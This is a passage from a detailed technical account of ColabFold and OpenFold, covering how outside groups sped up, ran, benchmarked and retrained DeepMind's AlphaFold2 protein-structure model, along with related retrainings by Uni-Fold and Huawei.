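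The server also saves time by searching clusters of sequences. The public catalogue UniRef100 held 277.5 million sequences, many of them close relatives, and a version called UniRef30 groups them into 29.3 million clusters. The server compares the query with one consensus sequence per cluster. When a cluster matches, the server aligns its members to the query and adds them to the alignment. Mirdita and colleagues put the speedup at about tenfold and found that consensus sequences also made the search more sensitive.

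The server searches UniRef30 three times. After each round, it builds a profile, which is a table of how common each amino acid is at each position among the relatives found so far. Searching with this profile in the next round can find more distant relatives. The server then uses the final profile to search an environmental database in the same way.

A search for a large protein family can return more sequences than a free Google machine can hold in memory, and most of them add little information. The server therefore drops near-duplicates and sorts the remaining sequences into five bins by percent identity to the query (0–20%, 20–40%, and so on). It keeps the 3,000 most diverse sequences in each bin but does not filter bins with fewer than 1,000.

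The team introduced the bins after a mistake in ColabFold's first week. To stop notebooks from crashing, it had set the server to keep only the 1,000 most diverse sequences overall. That merged the query's close relatives into a single representative and made some large alignments worse. According to ColabFold's update log, the team fixed the problem on 21 August and recommended that users resubmit any protein they had submitted since 16 August.

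The alignment goes back to the notebook, where AlphaFold2 runs on Google's GPU. DeepMind released five sets of weights, so the notebook produces five structures and ranks them by pLDDT.

### Fitting the databases into memory

MMseqs2 can answer single queries quickly only if its index stays in the server's working memory. AlphaFold2 uses two environmental databases, BFD with about 2.2 billion proteins and MGnify with about 300 million. Their sequences and names alone would have taken about 517 GB of memory.

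The team merged MGnify into BFD, which was already grouped into 64 million clusters. If an MGnify protein was more than 30% identical to a cluster's representative and the match covered at least 90% of the protein's length, the team added it to that cluster. They grouped the remaining proteins into new clusters, bringing the total to 182 million clusters. They then kept only the ten most diverse members of each cluster, which cut the database from 2.5 billion sequences to 513 million, and from 517 GB to 84 GB.

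The average cluster shrank from about 14 sequences to fewer than three. Most of the removed sequences came from large families, where their loss matters least because AlphaFold2's accuracy improves little beyond about 100 sequences.

The team also built a larger database, ColabFoldDB, by adding proteins from viruses and eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. BFD and MGnify cover eukaryotes poorly because eukaryotic genes are harder to identify in environmental DNA. For protein families with fewer than 30 members, ColabFoldDB gave more diverse alignments than the merged database. The public server switched to ColabFoldDB in March 2022.

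### How accurate it was

Mirdita and colleagues compared the methods on 91 domains from CASP14, using the mean TM-score:

| Method | Free-modelling targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, full databases and templates | 0.79 | 0.888 |
| ColabFold, merged BFD and MGnify | 0.826 | 0.887 |
| ColabFold, ColabFoldDB | 0.818 | 0.886 |
| DeepMind's notebook | 0.744 | – |

ColabFold matched AlphaFold2 overall and clearly beat DeepMind's notebook on the hardest targets, known as free-modelling targets. It also seems to have beaten AlphaFold2 on those targets, but the team had used them to tune ColabFold's search, so the result is only weak evidence that ColabFold is more accurate on hard targets.

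The other 63 domains make a fairer test. ColabFold averaged about 0.91 on them and AlphaFold2 about 0.93, assuming the means weight every domain equally. ColabFold ran without the templates that AlphaFold2 had, which may explain part of the difference. One small protein, T1084, accounts for roughly a third of it. ColabFold scored 0.457 on that protein, and 0.872 after the team switched off a filter in MMseqs2 that had interfered with the search.

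Mirdita and Steinegger also co-wrote a later study, which again found their own software, ColabFold, no more accurate than AlphaFold2. In *GPU-accelerated homology search with MMseqs2*, Kallenborn, Chacon and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaFold2 and two versions of ColabFold on the 20 free-modelling targets, all without templates. The mean TM-score was about 0.70 for each, with an uncertainty of 0.05. They scored whole targets instead of separate domains, so 0.70 is not comparable with the figures in the table.

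ColabFold also lets users change settings that DeepMind had fixed, such as the number of recycles (repeat passes through the network). Raising it from 3 to 12 increased the mean score on all targets from 0.887 to 0.898, with the largest gains for proteins with few known relatives. For some artificial proteins, which have no natural relatives, ColabFold predicted the correct structure only with the extra recycles. They require about three times as much computing by the network. AlphaFold2 would probably improve with more recycles too, so the 0.898 is not evidence that ColabFold is more accurate.

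### A microbe's proteins in two days

In the team's 2022 tests, ColabFold was about five times as fast as AlphaFold2 for a single protein, and the gain was much larger for big batches. The team demonstrated this on *Methanocaldococcus jannaschii*, a heat-loving microbe with 1,787 proteins, leaving out the 25 longer than 1,000 residues.

The sequence search for the remaining 1,762 proteins took 113 minutes on a 24-core machine, or about 4 seconds each. Predicting the structures took 46 hours on one Titan RTX, a high-end consumer GPU, or about 94 seconds each. The whole run took 48 hours. The team ran AlphaFold2 on 50 of the proteins and estimated that it would have needed about 90 times as long for the full set, or roughly six months.

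The faster search probably accounts for most of the difference, but the team also found two ways to save time on the GPU. One is early stopping. By default, AlphaFold2 runs five models with four passes each, even if the first pass gives a good structure. ColabFold can stop as soon as a structure reaches a chosen confidence, in this case a pLDDT of 85. Without early stopping, the run would have taken about 170 hours instead of 46.

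ColabFold also avoids recompiling the network for every protein. JAX, the framework AlphaFold2 runs on, compiles the network into GPU code for one input size. This takes minutes and normally has to be repeated for a protein of a different length. ColabFold sorts the proteins by length and pads each input by 10%, so code compiled for a 200-residue protein also works for proteins of up to 220 residues. It also compiles only one model and swaps in the other models' weights, which saves another seven minutes. The GPU work would have taken about 220 hours if ColabFold had recompiled for every protein and never stopped early, and early stopping saved more of that time than padding did.

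The average pLDDT was 88.8 with early stopping and 89.4 without it, compared with 89.8 for the same microbe's predictions in DeepMind's database. These differences are small, but pLDDT also triggered the early stopping, and the team did not compare these predictions with experimental structures.

A reviewer objected to the first version of this benchmark, according to the *Peer Review Information* published by Nature Methods. The team had run the search on a machine with 128 cores and 2 terabytes of memory. The reviewer called this "ridiculous overselling", since a notebook on Google's service has far less powerful hardware. The team agreed that the machine was oversized and repeated the search on the 24-core machine, where it took 113 minutes instead of 58. That machine still had 512 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary workstation.

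People who use ColabFold in a browser wait much longer than 98 seconds. *Cracking AlphaFold2*, a paper on teaching biochemistry, recommends ColabFold to colleges without a computing cluster and reports that predictions typically took 30 minutes to an hour. That is slow for a whole genome but quick enough for a biologist interested in one protein.

### Predicting complexes before DeepMind did

DeepMind first released AlphaFold2 for single chains only. On 19 July 2021, four days after the release, Yoshitaka Moriwaki, who later contributed to ColabFold, posted on Twitter that it could also predict complexes of two different proteins. The user had to join the two sequences with a long linker. ColabFold's developers made theirs from glycine, the smallest amino acid, which forms a flexible chain. AlphaFold2 then processed the pair as one long protein and often packed the two parts together correctly.

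The next day Minkyung Baek showed that the linker was unnecessary, because RoseTTAFold's jump in residue numbers worked in AlphaFold2 too. The jump works because AlphaFold2 receives the difference between each pair of resid
ues' numbers and treats all differences of 32 or more alike. If the second protein's numbers start more than 32 after the first protein's end, the network no longer treats the two ends as neighbours in a chain.

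Building the alignment was harder. Signs of coevolution between two proteins show up only if each row of the alignment holds both proteins from the same species. Finding such pairs is difficult, and many sequences have no partner. In a 2021 talk, Mirdita showed five predictions of a single CASP14 complex for each kind of alignment. One succeeded with unpaired sequences, about three with paired sequences, and all five with both kinds together. ColabFold adopted the combination.

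By October 2021, one group of structural biologists had used the improvised method to predict protein complexes with ColabFold. The predictions helped them determine the structure of the human nuclear pore complex, an enormous assembly that controls what moves in and out of the cell nucleus.

DeepMind published its own solution, AlphaFold-Multimer, as a preprint in October 2021, about eleven weeks after Moriwaki's post. This was a version of AlphaFold2 trained specifically on complexes. DeepMind had not released the code and weights when *Nature Methods* received the ColabFold manuscript on 29 October, but the ColabFold notebook was running the model by 11 November. The ColabFold team then compared the two approaches on 17 complexes. AlphaFold-Multimer's weights gave the best results overall, but the jump in residue numbers did better on some.

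Outside users thus got AlphaFold2 to do something new within days, without retraining it. They could change the residue numbers because DeepMind had released working code and weights. A server that only returned structures would not have allowed this. DeepMind, which could retrain the network, took longer but produced a more accurate method.

### How widely people used it

By the time of Mirdita's talk in 2021, ColabFold had predicted more than 400,000 structures. The RoseTTAFold server had received about 4,500 proteins in its first month or so. The different time periods can't explain such a large gap.

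Later figures measure use less directly. ClickHouse's download counter, *alphafold-colabfold*, shows about 2 million downloads of ColabFold's version of the AlphaFold2 code, including 79,000 in the latest month. Notebooks usually reinstall their software in every new session, so one user can account for many downloads. Each installation can also run many predictions or none.

Phenix, a software package for determining structures from experimental data, has a prediction server that uses ColabFold's search and adapted versions of its scripts. The server has completed more than 166,000 jobs. A group studying reef-building corals used ColabFold to predict the structures of coral proteins. Its paper, *Utilizing an artificial intelligence system to build the digital structural proteome*, concludes that ColabFold's claim to make protein folding accessible to all is "seemingly not an exaggeration".

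### Moving the search to GPUs

ColabFold's original search needs a great deal of memory for its index of short words. Kallenborn and colleagues, half of whom worked for the chipmaker NVIDIA, developed a version of MMseqs2 that runs on GPUs and needs no such index. It goes back to comparing the query with every sequence in the database, but with a calculation simple enough for a GPU to do very fast:

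M[i, j] = max(M[i−1, j−1] + Q[i, sⱼ], 0)

Here Q[i, sⱼ] is the score for placing the database protein's j-th amino acid at position i of the query, and M[i, j] is the running total for a match that ends there. If a stretch of the two proteins gives the scores 4, −1, 5, −9 and 3, the running totals are 4, 3, 8, 0 and 3. The total stops at 0 instead of falling to −1, so a bad stretch doesn't lower the score of a good one that follows. The highest total, 8, is the score of the match. Only the best-scoring proteins go on to a full alignment.

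The formula leaves out insertions and deletions, so each cell depends only on one cell in the row above, and a GPU can calculate many cells of a row at once. Without the index, memory use drops from about seven bytes per amino acid to one.

On the 20 CASP14 targets, AlphaFold2's standard pipeline took about 40 minutes per protein. ColabFold took about two minutes with the older version of MMseqs2. With the GPU search, it took 76 seconds, which is 31.8 times faster than AlphaFold2. The GPU search was 5.4 times faster than ColabFold's old search and 176 times faster than AlphaFold2's, but it made the whole ColabFold pipeline only 1.65 times faster because the neural network already took more time than the search.

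In *Highly efficient protein structure prediction on NVIDIA RTX Blackwell and Grace-Hopper*, Didi, Sohani and colleagues then sped up the network as well, reaching about 16 seconds per protein on a newer GPU. This was up to 131 times faster than AlphaFold2, although they ran only one of the five models in each case.

Such speeds matter most for very large projects. In March 2026, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues reported predictions for about 31 million pairs of proteins in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*. They built the alignments with the GPU search and ran AlphaFold-Multimer through ColabFold or OpenFold. About 1.75 million of the structures, all pairs of identical proteins, met their threshold for high confidence and went into the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, so DeepMind's public database came to rely partly on tools that outsiders had built around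 its model. EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* describes the work as a collaboration between EMBL-EBI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Seoul National University, where Steinegger works.

### What ColabFold depended on

ColabFold made AlphaFold2 widely accessible within a month of its release, much faster than anyone could have built or retrained a comparable model, because DeepMind had already done the hardest part. The reviewer who objected to the benchmark also found little new science in the manuscript, since the results came mostly from AlphaFold2, but still judged ColabFold an important contribution. The team replied that it had developed a new search workflow and made large batches practical. Both points are fair. ColabFold was substantial engineering, but it is little evidence of whether outsiders could have reached AlphaFold2's accuracy with a model of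 their own.

ColabFold's free service also depends on Google, because the GPU Google assigns determines the longest protein a user can predict. In 2022 the limit was about 1,000 residues on a GPU with 12 GB of memory and 1,400 on one with 16 GB; newer versions can handle about 2,000 on the 16 GB card. *Foldy*, a paper about another web tool for structure prediction, lists session timeouts, limited GPU power and poor support for large batches among the drawbacks of Google's notebooks. Users with their own GPU can avoid these limits by installing ColabFold locally, though it still gets its alignments from the shared server by default.

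That server is ColabFold's weakest point. In the 2022 paper, it was a single machine with 28 processor cores and 768 GB of memory. The Korean Bioinformation Center provided a new server in July 2022. The service is free, but ColabFold's documentation discourages large-scale use and notes that some users may not be allowed to send their sequences to an outside server. For an equally fast server, it recommends a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, but it advises against trying to set one up because such machines are rare.

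Other prediction programs came to depend on the same server. In December 2025 it stopped responding for some users of ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules. Kaser (2025), in *Re: ChimeraX Boltz prediction running eternally or failing submission to MSA server*, reported that predictions with Boltz, a newer open model, stalled while waiting for the server. It was working again by the next day. Tom Goddard, who answered for ChimeraX, wrote that there was "no substitute for that server". Goddard had tried the GPU search on a machine with 64 GB of memory. It took about 30 seconds per protein in a batch of 500, but a single search took about five minutes, compared with 30 to 60 seconds on the ColabFold server.

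People who can wait have alternatives. Anyone can download the 940 GB of databases and run the search locally. Galaxy (2024), a public platform for biological computing, runs ColabFold entirely on its own machines and limits each user to two searches and four structure predictions at a time.

ColabFold's dependence on DeepMind's weights was more fundamental. The paper's title described ColabFold as making protein folding "accessible to all", but the licence on the weights at first barred commercial use. The same reviewer pointed out that this made the title untrue and that the notebook did not mention the restriction. The team added a notice. DeepMind then lifted the restriction in January 2022, and the team did the same for its own databases. Companies had waited about five months after the preprint, and the ColabFold team could not have shortened that wait. If DeepMind had kept the weights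 to itself, ColabFold could still have offered RoseTTAFold, which it also supported, but the predictions would have been much less accurate.

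## OpenFold: retraining AlphaFold2 from its published description

ColabFold let people run AlphaFold2 and change its inputs, but nobody outside DeepMind could train the network on new data, because the July 2021 release contained neither the training code nor the alignments. The OpenFold team, based in Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, supplied both. They wrote the missing code, rebuilt the training data and trained the network from random starting weights.

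### Why retrain a model that was already free

Ahdritz and colleagues explain that the practical reason for retraining AlphaFold2 was to adapt the network to new tasks, as DeepMind had done with AlphaFold-Multimer. Before OpenFold, a company that wanted a version for predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins had to hope that DeepMind would build one.

Retraining also allows experiments that are impossible with finished weights, such as testing whether AlphaFold2 can predict a kind of fold that was absent from its training data. DeepMind trained the released weights on structures from across the PDB, so a correct prediction may only mean that the network had learned from a similar protein. To test this, a researcher has to remove every protein with that fold from the training data and train the network again.

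DeepMind's ban on commercial use of its weights was another reason at first. The ban ended five months before OpenFold's weights came out, but companies joined the project anyway. The OpenFold consortium's press release of 28 June 2022 names four of them as founding members alongside AlQuraishi's laboratory: Arzeda, Cyrus Biotechnology, Outpace Bio and Genentech's Prescient Design. Lucas Nivon, the chief executive of Cyrus, stressed that OpenFold's release included the full training code, which companies could use to make specialised models for drug discovery.

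### From first code to journal paper

| Step | Date | Months after AlphaFold2's paper |
|---|---|---|
| First archived code | 18 November 2021 | 4 |
| Weights, training code and data | 22 June 2022 | 11 |
| Preprint | November 2022 | 16 |
| Paper in *Nature Methods* | 14 May 2024 | 34 |

The archived version, OpenFold (2021), reproduced DeepMind's inference code in PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning framework. According to OpenFold's release notes, the first release lacked some features needed for full training, including support for self-distillation. The team announced the weights on Twitter on 22 June 2022, about 19 months after the CASP14 result, and published them with the training data.

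*Nature Methods* received the OpenFold manuscript on 14 August 2023, more than a year after the weights became publicly available, so the journal's publication date is a poor measure of how long the work took.

### Checking the network against DeepMind's

A mistake in a neural network's code is often hard to notice, because the network may still train but end up less accurate. The OpenFold team wrote its code to run with DeepMind's weights unchanged, so it could catch many such mistakes before training by comparing OpenFold's outputs with AlphaFold2's part by part. For most parts, the target in the tests described in OpenFold's documentation is a difference of no more than 0.0001 in any number.

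According to the same documentation, the team followed DeepMind's code wherever it disagreed with the *Nature* paper. OpenFold therefore reproduced AlphaFold2 from the paper, the inference code and the weights together. With the paper alone, the team could not have run these comparisons and would have copied any errors in the text.

The comparisons covered only what was in the inference code, mainly the architecture. The team had to reproduce the training procedure from the written description alone, and most of the surprises came in that part of the work.

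Memory was another problem. AlphaFold2 has only about 93 million parameters, but training it produces intermediate results so large that a single table can take up 12 GB. An early version of OpenFold often crashed when it had allocated as little as 40% of the GPU's memory, because PyTorch had split the rest into pieces too small to use. The team wrote its own GPU code for the attention steps. For one of those steps, the new code needed a fifth as much peak memory as ordinary PyTorch code.

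OpenFold could also be trained on older GPUs such as the V100, which many universities had. These chips lack hardware support for bfloat16, the compact number format AlphaFold2 uses in training. OpenFold made predictions three to four times faster than AlphaFold2. On a single GPU, it could handle more than 4,000 residues, whereas AlphaFold2 crashed beyond 2,500.

### Rebuilding the alignments

DeepMind had named its sequence databases, so others could rebuild the alignments if they had enough computing power. The result is OpenProteinSet, which Ahdritz and colleagues estimate took more than four million hours of computation. The Flatiron Institute, a New York research institute, donated the computing time. The largest public collection until then, ProteinNet, had alignments for about 100,000 PDB structures, and its data stopped in May 2016.

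The team used the same search programs as DeepMind to make three alignments for each of about 140,000 distinct protein chains in the PDB. One alignment came from UniRef90, one from MGnify, and one from BFD and Uniclust30 together. The team trained OpenFold on about 132,000 distinct chains.

Most of the alignments were for proteins without a known structure, which self-distillation needs. The team began with Uniclust30, a database that groups known proteins into clusters of similar sequences, and searched it with a representative of every cluster. This gave about 16 million alignments. Many of them overlapped heavily, so the team reduced them in two steps:

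1. It removed the alignment whose representative appeared in the largest number of other alignments, and repeated this until each remaining representative appeared only in its own.
2. It dropped proteins shorter than 200 or longer than 1,024 residues, and those with fewer than 200 sequences in their alignment.

This left 270,262 alignments. DeepMind had started from the same database and ended with 355,993, nearly a third more. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect the discrepancy arose in the first step, which the AlphaFold2 paper describes somewhat ambiguously.

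The order in which a program removes overlapping proteins can change how many it keeps. Suppose proteins A and B appear in each other's alignments, and so do B and C, but A and C do not. B appears in the most other alignments, so OpenFold's rule removes B and keeps A and C. A program that worked down the list would remove A, then B, and keep only C.

Other groups had run into the same lack of data. *PSP* (2022) introduced a public dataset it described as "million-level", because existing open datasets were far too small for training modern predictors. The dataset has 570,000 sequences with experimental structures and 745,000 with predicted ones. Its alignments came from MMseqs2, the faster search program that ColabFold uses.

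### Training on AlphaFold2's own predictions

The OpenFold team also needed structures for the 270,262 proteins. It would have had to train twice, as DeepMind had, to produce them independently. The team considered the cost prohibitive and instead predicted the structures with DeepMind's released weights.

These AlphaFold2 predictions made up about three quarters of OpenFold's training examples, and experimental structures made up the rest. The first and longest training phase had 10 million examples, of which about 7.5 million were fragments of AlphaFold2 predictions. The team masked residues where AlphaFold2's confidence was low (a pLDDT below 50 on the 100-point scale), so OpenFold learned mostly from the parts that were probably right.

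OpenFold's distillation structures came from a better model than the one DeepMind used to produce AlphaFold2's. According to the blog seongokryu, DeepMind used an earlier model trained only on the PDB, while OpenFold's structures came from the finished AlphaFold2, which had already benefited from self-distillation.

| | AlphaFold2 | OpenFold |
|---|---|---|
| Latest PDB structures | April 2018 | December 2021 |
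| Self-distillation proteins | 355,993 | 270,262 |
| Source of their structures | earlier AlphaFold2 model | finished AlphaFold2 |
| Examples per training step | 128 | 132 |
| Hardware | 128 TPU v3 cores | 44 A100 GPUs |

OpenFold was therefore only a partly independent reproduction. Its starting weights were random, but training on AlphaFold2's predictions could pass on some of that model's accuracy, and probably some of its errors.

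Ahdritz and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that gives some idea of how well the network does without AlphaFold2's predictions. They trained 15 models on PDB structures alone, each starting from different random weights, and stopped after 10,000 steps. The models' mean lDDT-Cα on recent CAMEO targets was 0.866, with a range from 0.848 to 0.881. The full OpenFold model scored 0.907 on the same targets, after more than 75,000 steps in its first training phase alone. The 0.04 difference reflects both the longer training and AlphaFold2's predictions, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. But the network clearly gets most of its accuracy from experimental structures.

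### The training run and its cost

The team used a shortened training schedule from the supplement to the AlphaFold2 paper. It had three phases:

1. Initial training used 10 million examples, cut to fragments of 256 residues.
2. Fine-tuning used 1.5 million examples, with fragments of 384 residues and more aligned sequences. It added a penalty for physically impossible structures, such as ones with overlapping atoms.
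3. A short last phase of 0.5 million examples taught the network to estimate the TM-score of its own predictions.

Each of the 44 GPUs processed one protein at a time. DeepMind had updated AlphaFold2's weights after every 128 proteins, so the OpenFold team updated its model's weights after every three rounds, or 132 proteins.

Training OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 47 days on 44 GPUs. One AlphaFold2 run used a comparable amount, roughly 26,000 to 53,000 GPU-hours by DeepMind's conversion. NVIDIA's *Optimizing OpenFold Training for Drug Discovery* gives a lower figure for OpenFold of about 25,000 GPU-hours, based on just over 8 days on 128 A100s. The OpenFold team's total may be higher partly because it fine-tuned a second set of models that work without templates.

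At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 50,000 GPU-hours would cost about $100,000, excluding alignments, test runs and salaries. A well-funded laboratory could pay that once, but few could do so repeatedly. The OpenFold team relied on computing from several donors, including the Flatiron Institute, NVIDIA, the Texas Advanced Computing Center and the AI company Stability AI.

During the first phase of training, a bug removed the templates from all the AlphaFold2-predicted examples, so the network received templates only with the experimental ones. The team fixed this for the later phases and ran them slightly longer, but did not have the resources to start again. The bug did not noticeably reduce OpenFold's overall accuracy, but OpenFold did worse than AlphaFold2 on some specialised tasks that depend on templates, and it seems not to use a template's amino acid sequence. Models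 trained in shorter runs after the fix used templates as effectively as AlphaFold2 does.

Another mistake was in gradient clipping, which limits how far one training step can change the weights. AlphaFold2 applies the limit to each protein separately, but OpenFold applied it to the whole batch. The Uni-Fold team, which also retrained AlphaFold2, noticed the difference and found the original method slightly more accurate.

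### How close OpenFold came

Ahdritz and colleagues report that OpenFold's mean lDDT-Cα was 0.911 on nearly 200 CAMEO targets from late 2021 and early 2022, compared with 0.913 for AlphaFold2. OpenFold's notes on its weights list ten individual snapshots from different points in training, which score slightly lower, between 0.901 and 0.910.

The CAMEO comparison probably makes OpenFold look slightly better than it is, because the team chose snapshots that scored well on these same targets. The training data also ran to December 2021, within the three months the targets came from. The team describes the targets as unseen but does not explain how it kept them out of the training data.

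CASP15, the 2022 round, is a better test because its targets came after the training data ended. OpenFold was still training during much of the competition, so the team ran both models afterwards on the 90 domains with public structures. OpenFold's mean GDT_TS was 73.8 (95% confidence interval 68.6 to 78.8), and AlphaFold2's was 74.6 (69.7 to 79.2). OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold2 on exactly half of the domains.

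Those intervals are wide mainly because some targets are much harder than others, and both models were tested on the same ones. The even split is therefore more informative than the overlap between the intervals. OpenFold matched AlphaFold2 for practical purposes, although its training data included more than three extra years of PDB structures. The published scores do not support one founder's claim, in the consortium's June 2022 press release, that OpenFold was more accurate than AlphaFold2 on average.

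### Most of the accuracy came in the first two days

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of its total training time. On 44 GPUs, that takes a day and a half. It reached 95% after 2,500 GPU-hours, which takes less than two and a half days.

Ninety per cent of the final score is an lDDT-Cα of about 0.82. A model at that level would not match AlphaFold2, but it is good enough to show whether a change to the network or its data helps. By training only to that level, a laboratory can try about 30 ideas with the compute of one full run. For comparison, RoseTTAFold's final training took about 5,400 GPU-hours on older GPUs. The compute needed for a single run would not by itself have kept an academic group from getting most of AlphaFold2's accuracy, if the group had known the design and been able to fit it in memory.

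Fine-tuning improved accuracy only slightly for the compute it used. The snapshot from the end of the first phase scored 0.9088 on CAMEO, and the best one after all three phases scored 0.9097. Even on proteins longer than 500 residues, fine-tuning made only a modest difference. It mainly removed chemically impossible details, and did so soon after it began. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that others could shorten it considerably.

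The OpenFold team also saved the model's predictions throughout training and found that it learned local shapes first and only later how they fit together. After 1,000 steps, it could predict many ten-residue fragments roughly correctly, with a mean GDT_TS above 50, but whole proteins scored below 10. By step 3,000, the scores were about 90 for fragments and 70 for whole proteins.

### The runs that stalled

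Some training runs failed for no apparent reason. In a normal run, the lDDT-Cα on the validation targets rose rapidly to about 0.83 after a few thousand steps. In others, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. Outside developers who used OpenFold's code saw runs stall at about the same values, even on different computers and with modified networks. If they let a stalled run continue past 10,000 steps, its score would usually jump above 0.8, and the run would then train normally.

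The cause was a cap on large errors in AlphaFold2's main loss, frame-aligned point error. Because of this cap, which the developers call clamping, the network learns nothing from small improvements to badly placed atoms. If the cap is 10 Å and an atom is 40 Å from its true position, moving it 5 Å closer leaves the loss unchanged. Early in training, most atoms are far from their true positions.

AlphaFold2's procedure therefore leaves the loss uncapped in some training steps. At each step, it caps the loss either for all 128 proteins in the batch, with 90% probability, or for none of them. As a result, about nine in ten early steps provide little useful information, and an unlucky run may get stuck.

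Arkadiusz Nowaczynski, later a co-author of the paper, contributed a fix to OpenFold's code that makes the random choice separately for each protein. The loss is still capped for 90% of proteins overall, but it is now uncapped for about 13 of the 128 proteins in each batch, on average. The chance that a batch has none is about one in 700,000.

Two of five test runs with the old procedure learned quickly. The other three stalled, and only two of them recovered, both late. All 15 runs with the new procedure learned quickly, and training reached high accuracy about 30% faster. Final accuracy hardly changed, with a model the team trained to completion using the new procedure scoring 0.902 on CAMEO. The main OpenFold run had used the old procedure and happened not to stall.

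The team never determined whether the stalling comes from AlphaFold2's design or from an undiscovered error in OpenFold. DeepMind may have had such runs and restarted them, or may never have had any. Papers rarely include this kind of know-how, so a group that follows the published recipe and sees its score stuck at 0.33 must decide whether to look for a bug, start again or wait, and each choice uses computing time. The OpenFold team and its users learned what to do only by running the training many times.

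### Training on a fraction of the data

Because short runs were so informative, the team could test how much data the network needs. It trained new models on random samples of between 1,000 and 17,000 protein chains from the PDB, for at least 7,000 steps each. It did not train these models on AlphaFold2's predictions, which would have introduced information from the full dataset.

When trained on 10,000 chains, or 7.6% of the total, OpenFold exceeded an lDDT-Cα of 0.81. A model trained on all the PDB data peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. Training on only 1,000 chains gave a score of 0.64. The first AlphaFold, which was trained on more than 100,000 chains and won CASP13 in 2018, had a median score of 0.62 in that competition.

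Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold2's design made it 100 times more data-efficient than its predecessor. That figure is rough because the two scores come from different proteins, one is a median, and OpenFold could search newer and larger sequence databases for its alignments. But even a tenfold improvement would be remarkable, since experimental structures are expensive.

A random sample of 10,000 chains still contains most kinds of fold. To test the network on unfamiliar ones, the team used CATH, a classification that sorts protein domains by shape. CATH's broadest level, class, depends mainly on the proportion of helices (coiled stretches of chain) and sheets (extended stretches lying side by side). Within each class, architectures differ in how these elements are arranged in space, and within each architecture, topologies differ in how the chain connects them. The team held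 out some topologies or architectures entirely, then trained on all or some of the rest. These are the scores on the usual CAMEO targets:

| Share of the remaining groups used | Topologies | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

The variety of the training data mattered more than its quantity. A model trained on 10% of the topologies, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. But a model trained on half of the topologies did nearly as well as one trained on all of them.

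In the most extreme test, the team trained one model almost entirely on helical proteins and another almost entirely on proteins made of sheets. Both scored above 0.7 on domains with plenty of helices and sheets. The helix-trained model placed the chain roughly correctly where a sheet should be, but not precisely enough to form one. Each training set did contain a few examples of the rarer structure, so neither model was tested on a structure entirely absent from its training data.

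These results fit the order in which the network learns. If it builds structures from local patterns that recur in many folds, it doesn't need an example of every fold.

The team acknowledges that the short runs have limits. Models trained this briefly do not learn the rarer local shapes, such as unusual kinds of helix. They also lack the fully trained model's ability to tell accurate structures from inaccurate ones. The tests show how much data the network needs to reach about 0.8, but not how much it needs to reach 0.91.

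### Whether design or data held rivals back

Other groups mainly lacked AlphaFold2's network design and training procedure. The experiments suggest that a shortage of experimental structures did not hold them back. They could all use the PDB, and RoseTTAFold's training set had 22,922 clusters of similar proteins, more than twice as many as the 10,000 chains that took OpenFold past 0.81. The BFD sequence database was also available to them, since DeepMind's collaborators had released it publicly, and several CASP teams used it.

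Self-distillation complicates this conclusion. It gave AlphaFold2 hundreds of thousands of additional training examples, but any group with a good enough model could have produced such examples from public sequences. The advantage came from the method and the computing power to train twice.

Ahdritz and colleagues caution that AlphaFold2 learns to predict a structure from an alignment, and that coevolution in the alignment already reveals a good deal about the structure, even to methods that train on no experimental structures. A model trained on 1,000 structures has therefore learned from far more than 1,000 proteins, because each one comes with its relatives from databases of billions of sequences. When Jumper and colleagues left out two such databases, BFD and MGnify, at prediction time, AlphaFold2's mean GDT_TS on the CASP14 targets fell by 6.1 points, mostly because the predictions for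 a few proteins became much less accurate.

This caveat hardly affects the comparison with rivals, who had similar alignments, but it matters much more for other molecules. OpenFold's results do not show that the design would work where coevolution offers little help. The network's ability to learn from just 1,000 examples may therefore not extend to RNA, which had only 1,664 structures in the PDB when the team wrote its paper.

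Data may also matter more for later models that predict proteins together with other molecules. The blog seongokryu argues that data is now as important as architecture and increasingly distinguishes competing models. It cites tests of one such model, SeedFold, whose accuracy dropped immediately when the developers stopped using predicted structures partway through training.

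## Other retrainings and the fall in training time

Other groups also retrained AlphaFold2, at least one of them before the OpenFold team. Between December 2021 and July 2022, three Chinese companies, DP Technology, Huawei and Baidu, reported retrained models and published their code. Engineers elsewhere worked on speeding up training, and by 2024 the first phase, which had taken DeepMind a week, took less than ten hours.

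### Three more retrainings

DP Technology, a Beijing company that makes drug design software, released Uni-Fold on 8 December 2021, less than five months after DeepMind's paper. Sun Weijie, the company's founder, told the Chinese newspaper 科普时报 (2021) that DeepMind had opened up the product but not the production line. Uni-Fold's developers modified DeepMind's inference code and added the missing training scripts, according to the project's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Uni-Fold-jax*.

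The first Uni-Fold trained on 128 GPUs and had a mean lDDT-Cα of 82.6 on the CASP14 proteins. The newspaper described this as close to AlphaFold2 but didn't give AlphaFold2's score. In April 2022 DP Technology reported a score of 86 for a version rewritten in PyTorch, which it called slightly above AlphaFold2. If both tests used the same proteins, the first version was about three points below AlphaFold2.

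Huawei retrained AlphaFold2 with Peking University, Changping Laboratory and others, using Huawei's own AI framework, MindSpore, and its Ascend 910 chips. Like OpenFold, they trained partly on structures that AlphaFold2 had predicted. *PSP*, the paper that introduced their dataset, shows that DeepMind's training procedure needed changes. With dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the model's TM-score on CASP14 levelled off at 0.79. Without dropout it reached 0.84, but training became unstable. The team fixed this mainly by training on each predicted structure about once every 10,000 steps. The final score was 0.86, the same as with DeepMind's weights.

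The team had watched the CASP14 score while making these changes, so it may slightly overstate the model's accuracy. The blind CAMEO test was fairer, and the model ranked first there between 25 March and 16 April 2022. On the 51 targets that all the listed servers predicted, its lDDT was 87.2, compared with 86.8 for a server that, judging by its name, ran the original AlphaFold2. Such a small lead could easily come from different alignments, but the result is good evidence that the two models were about equally accurate.

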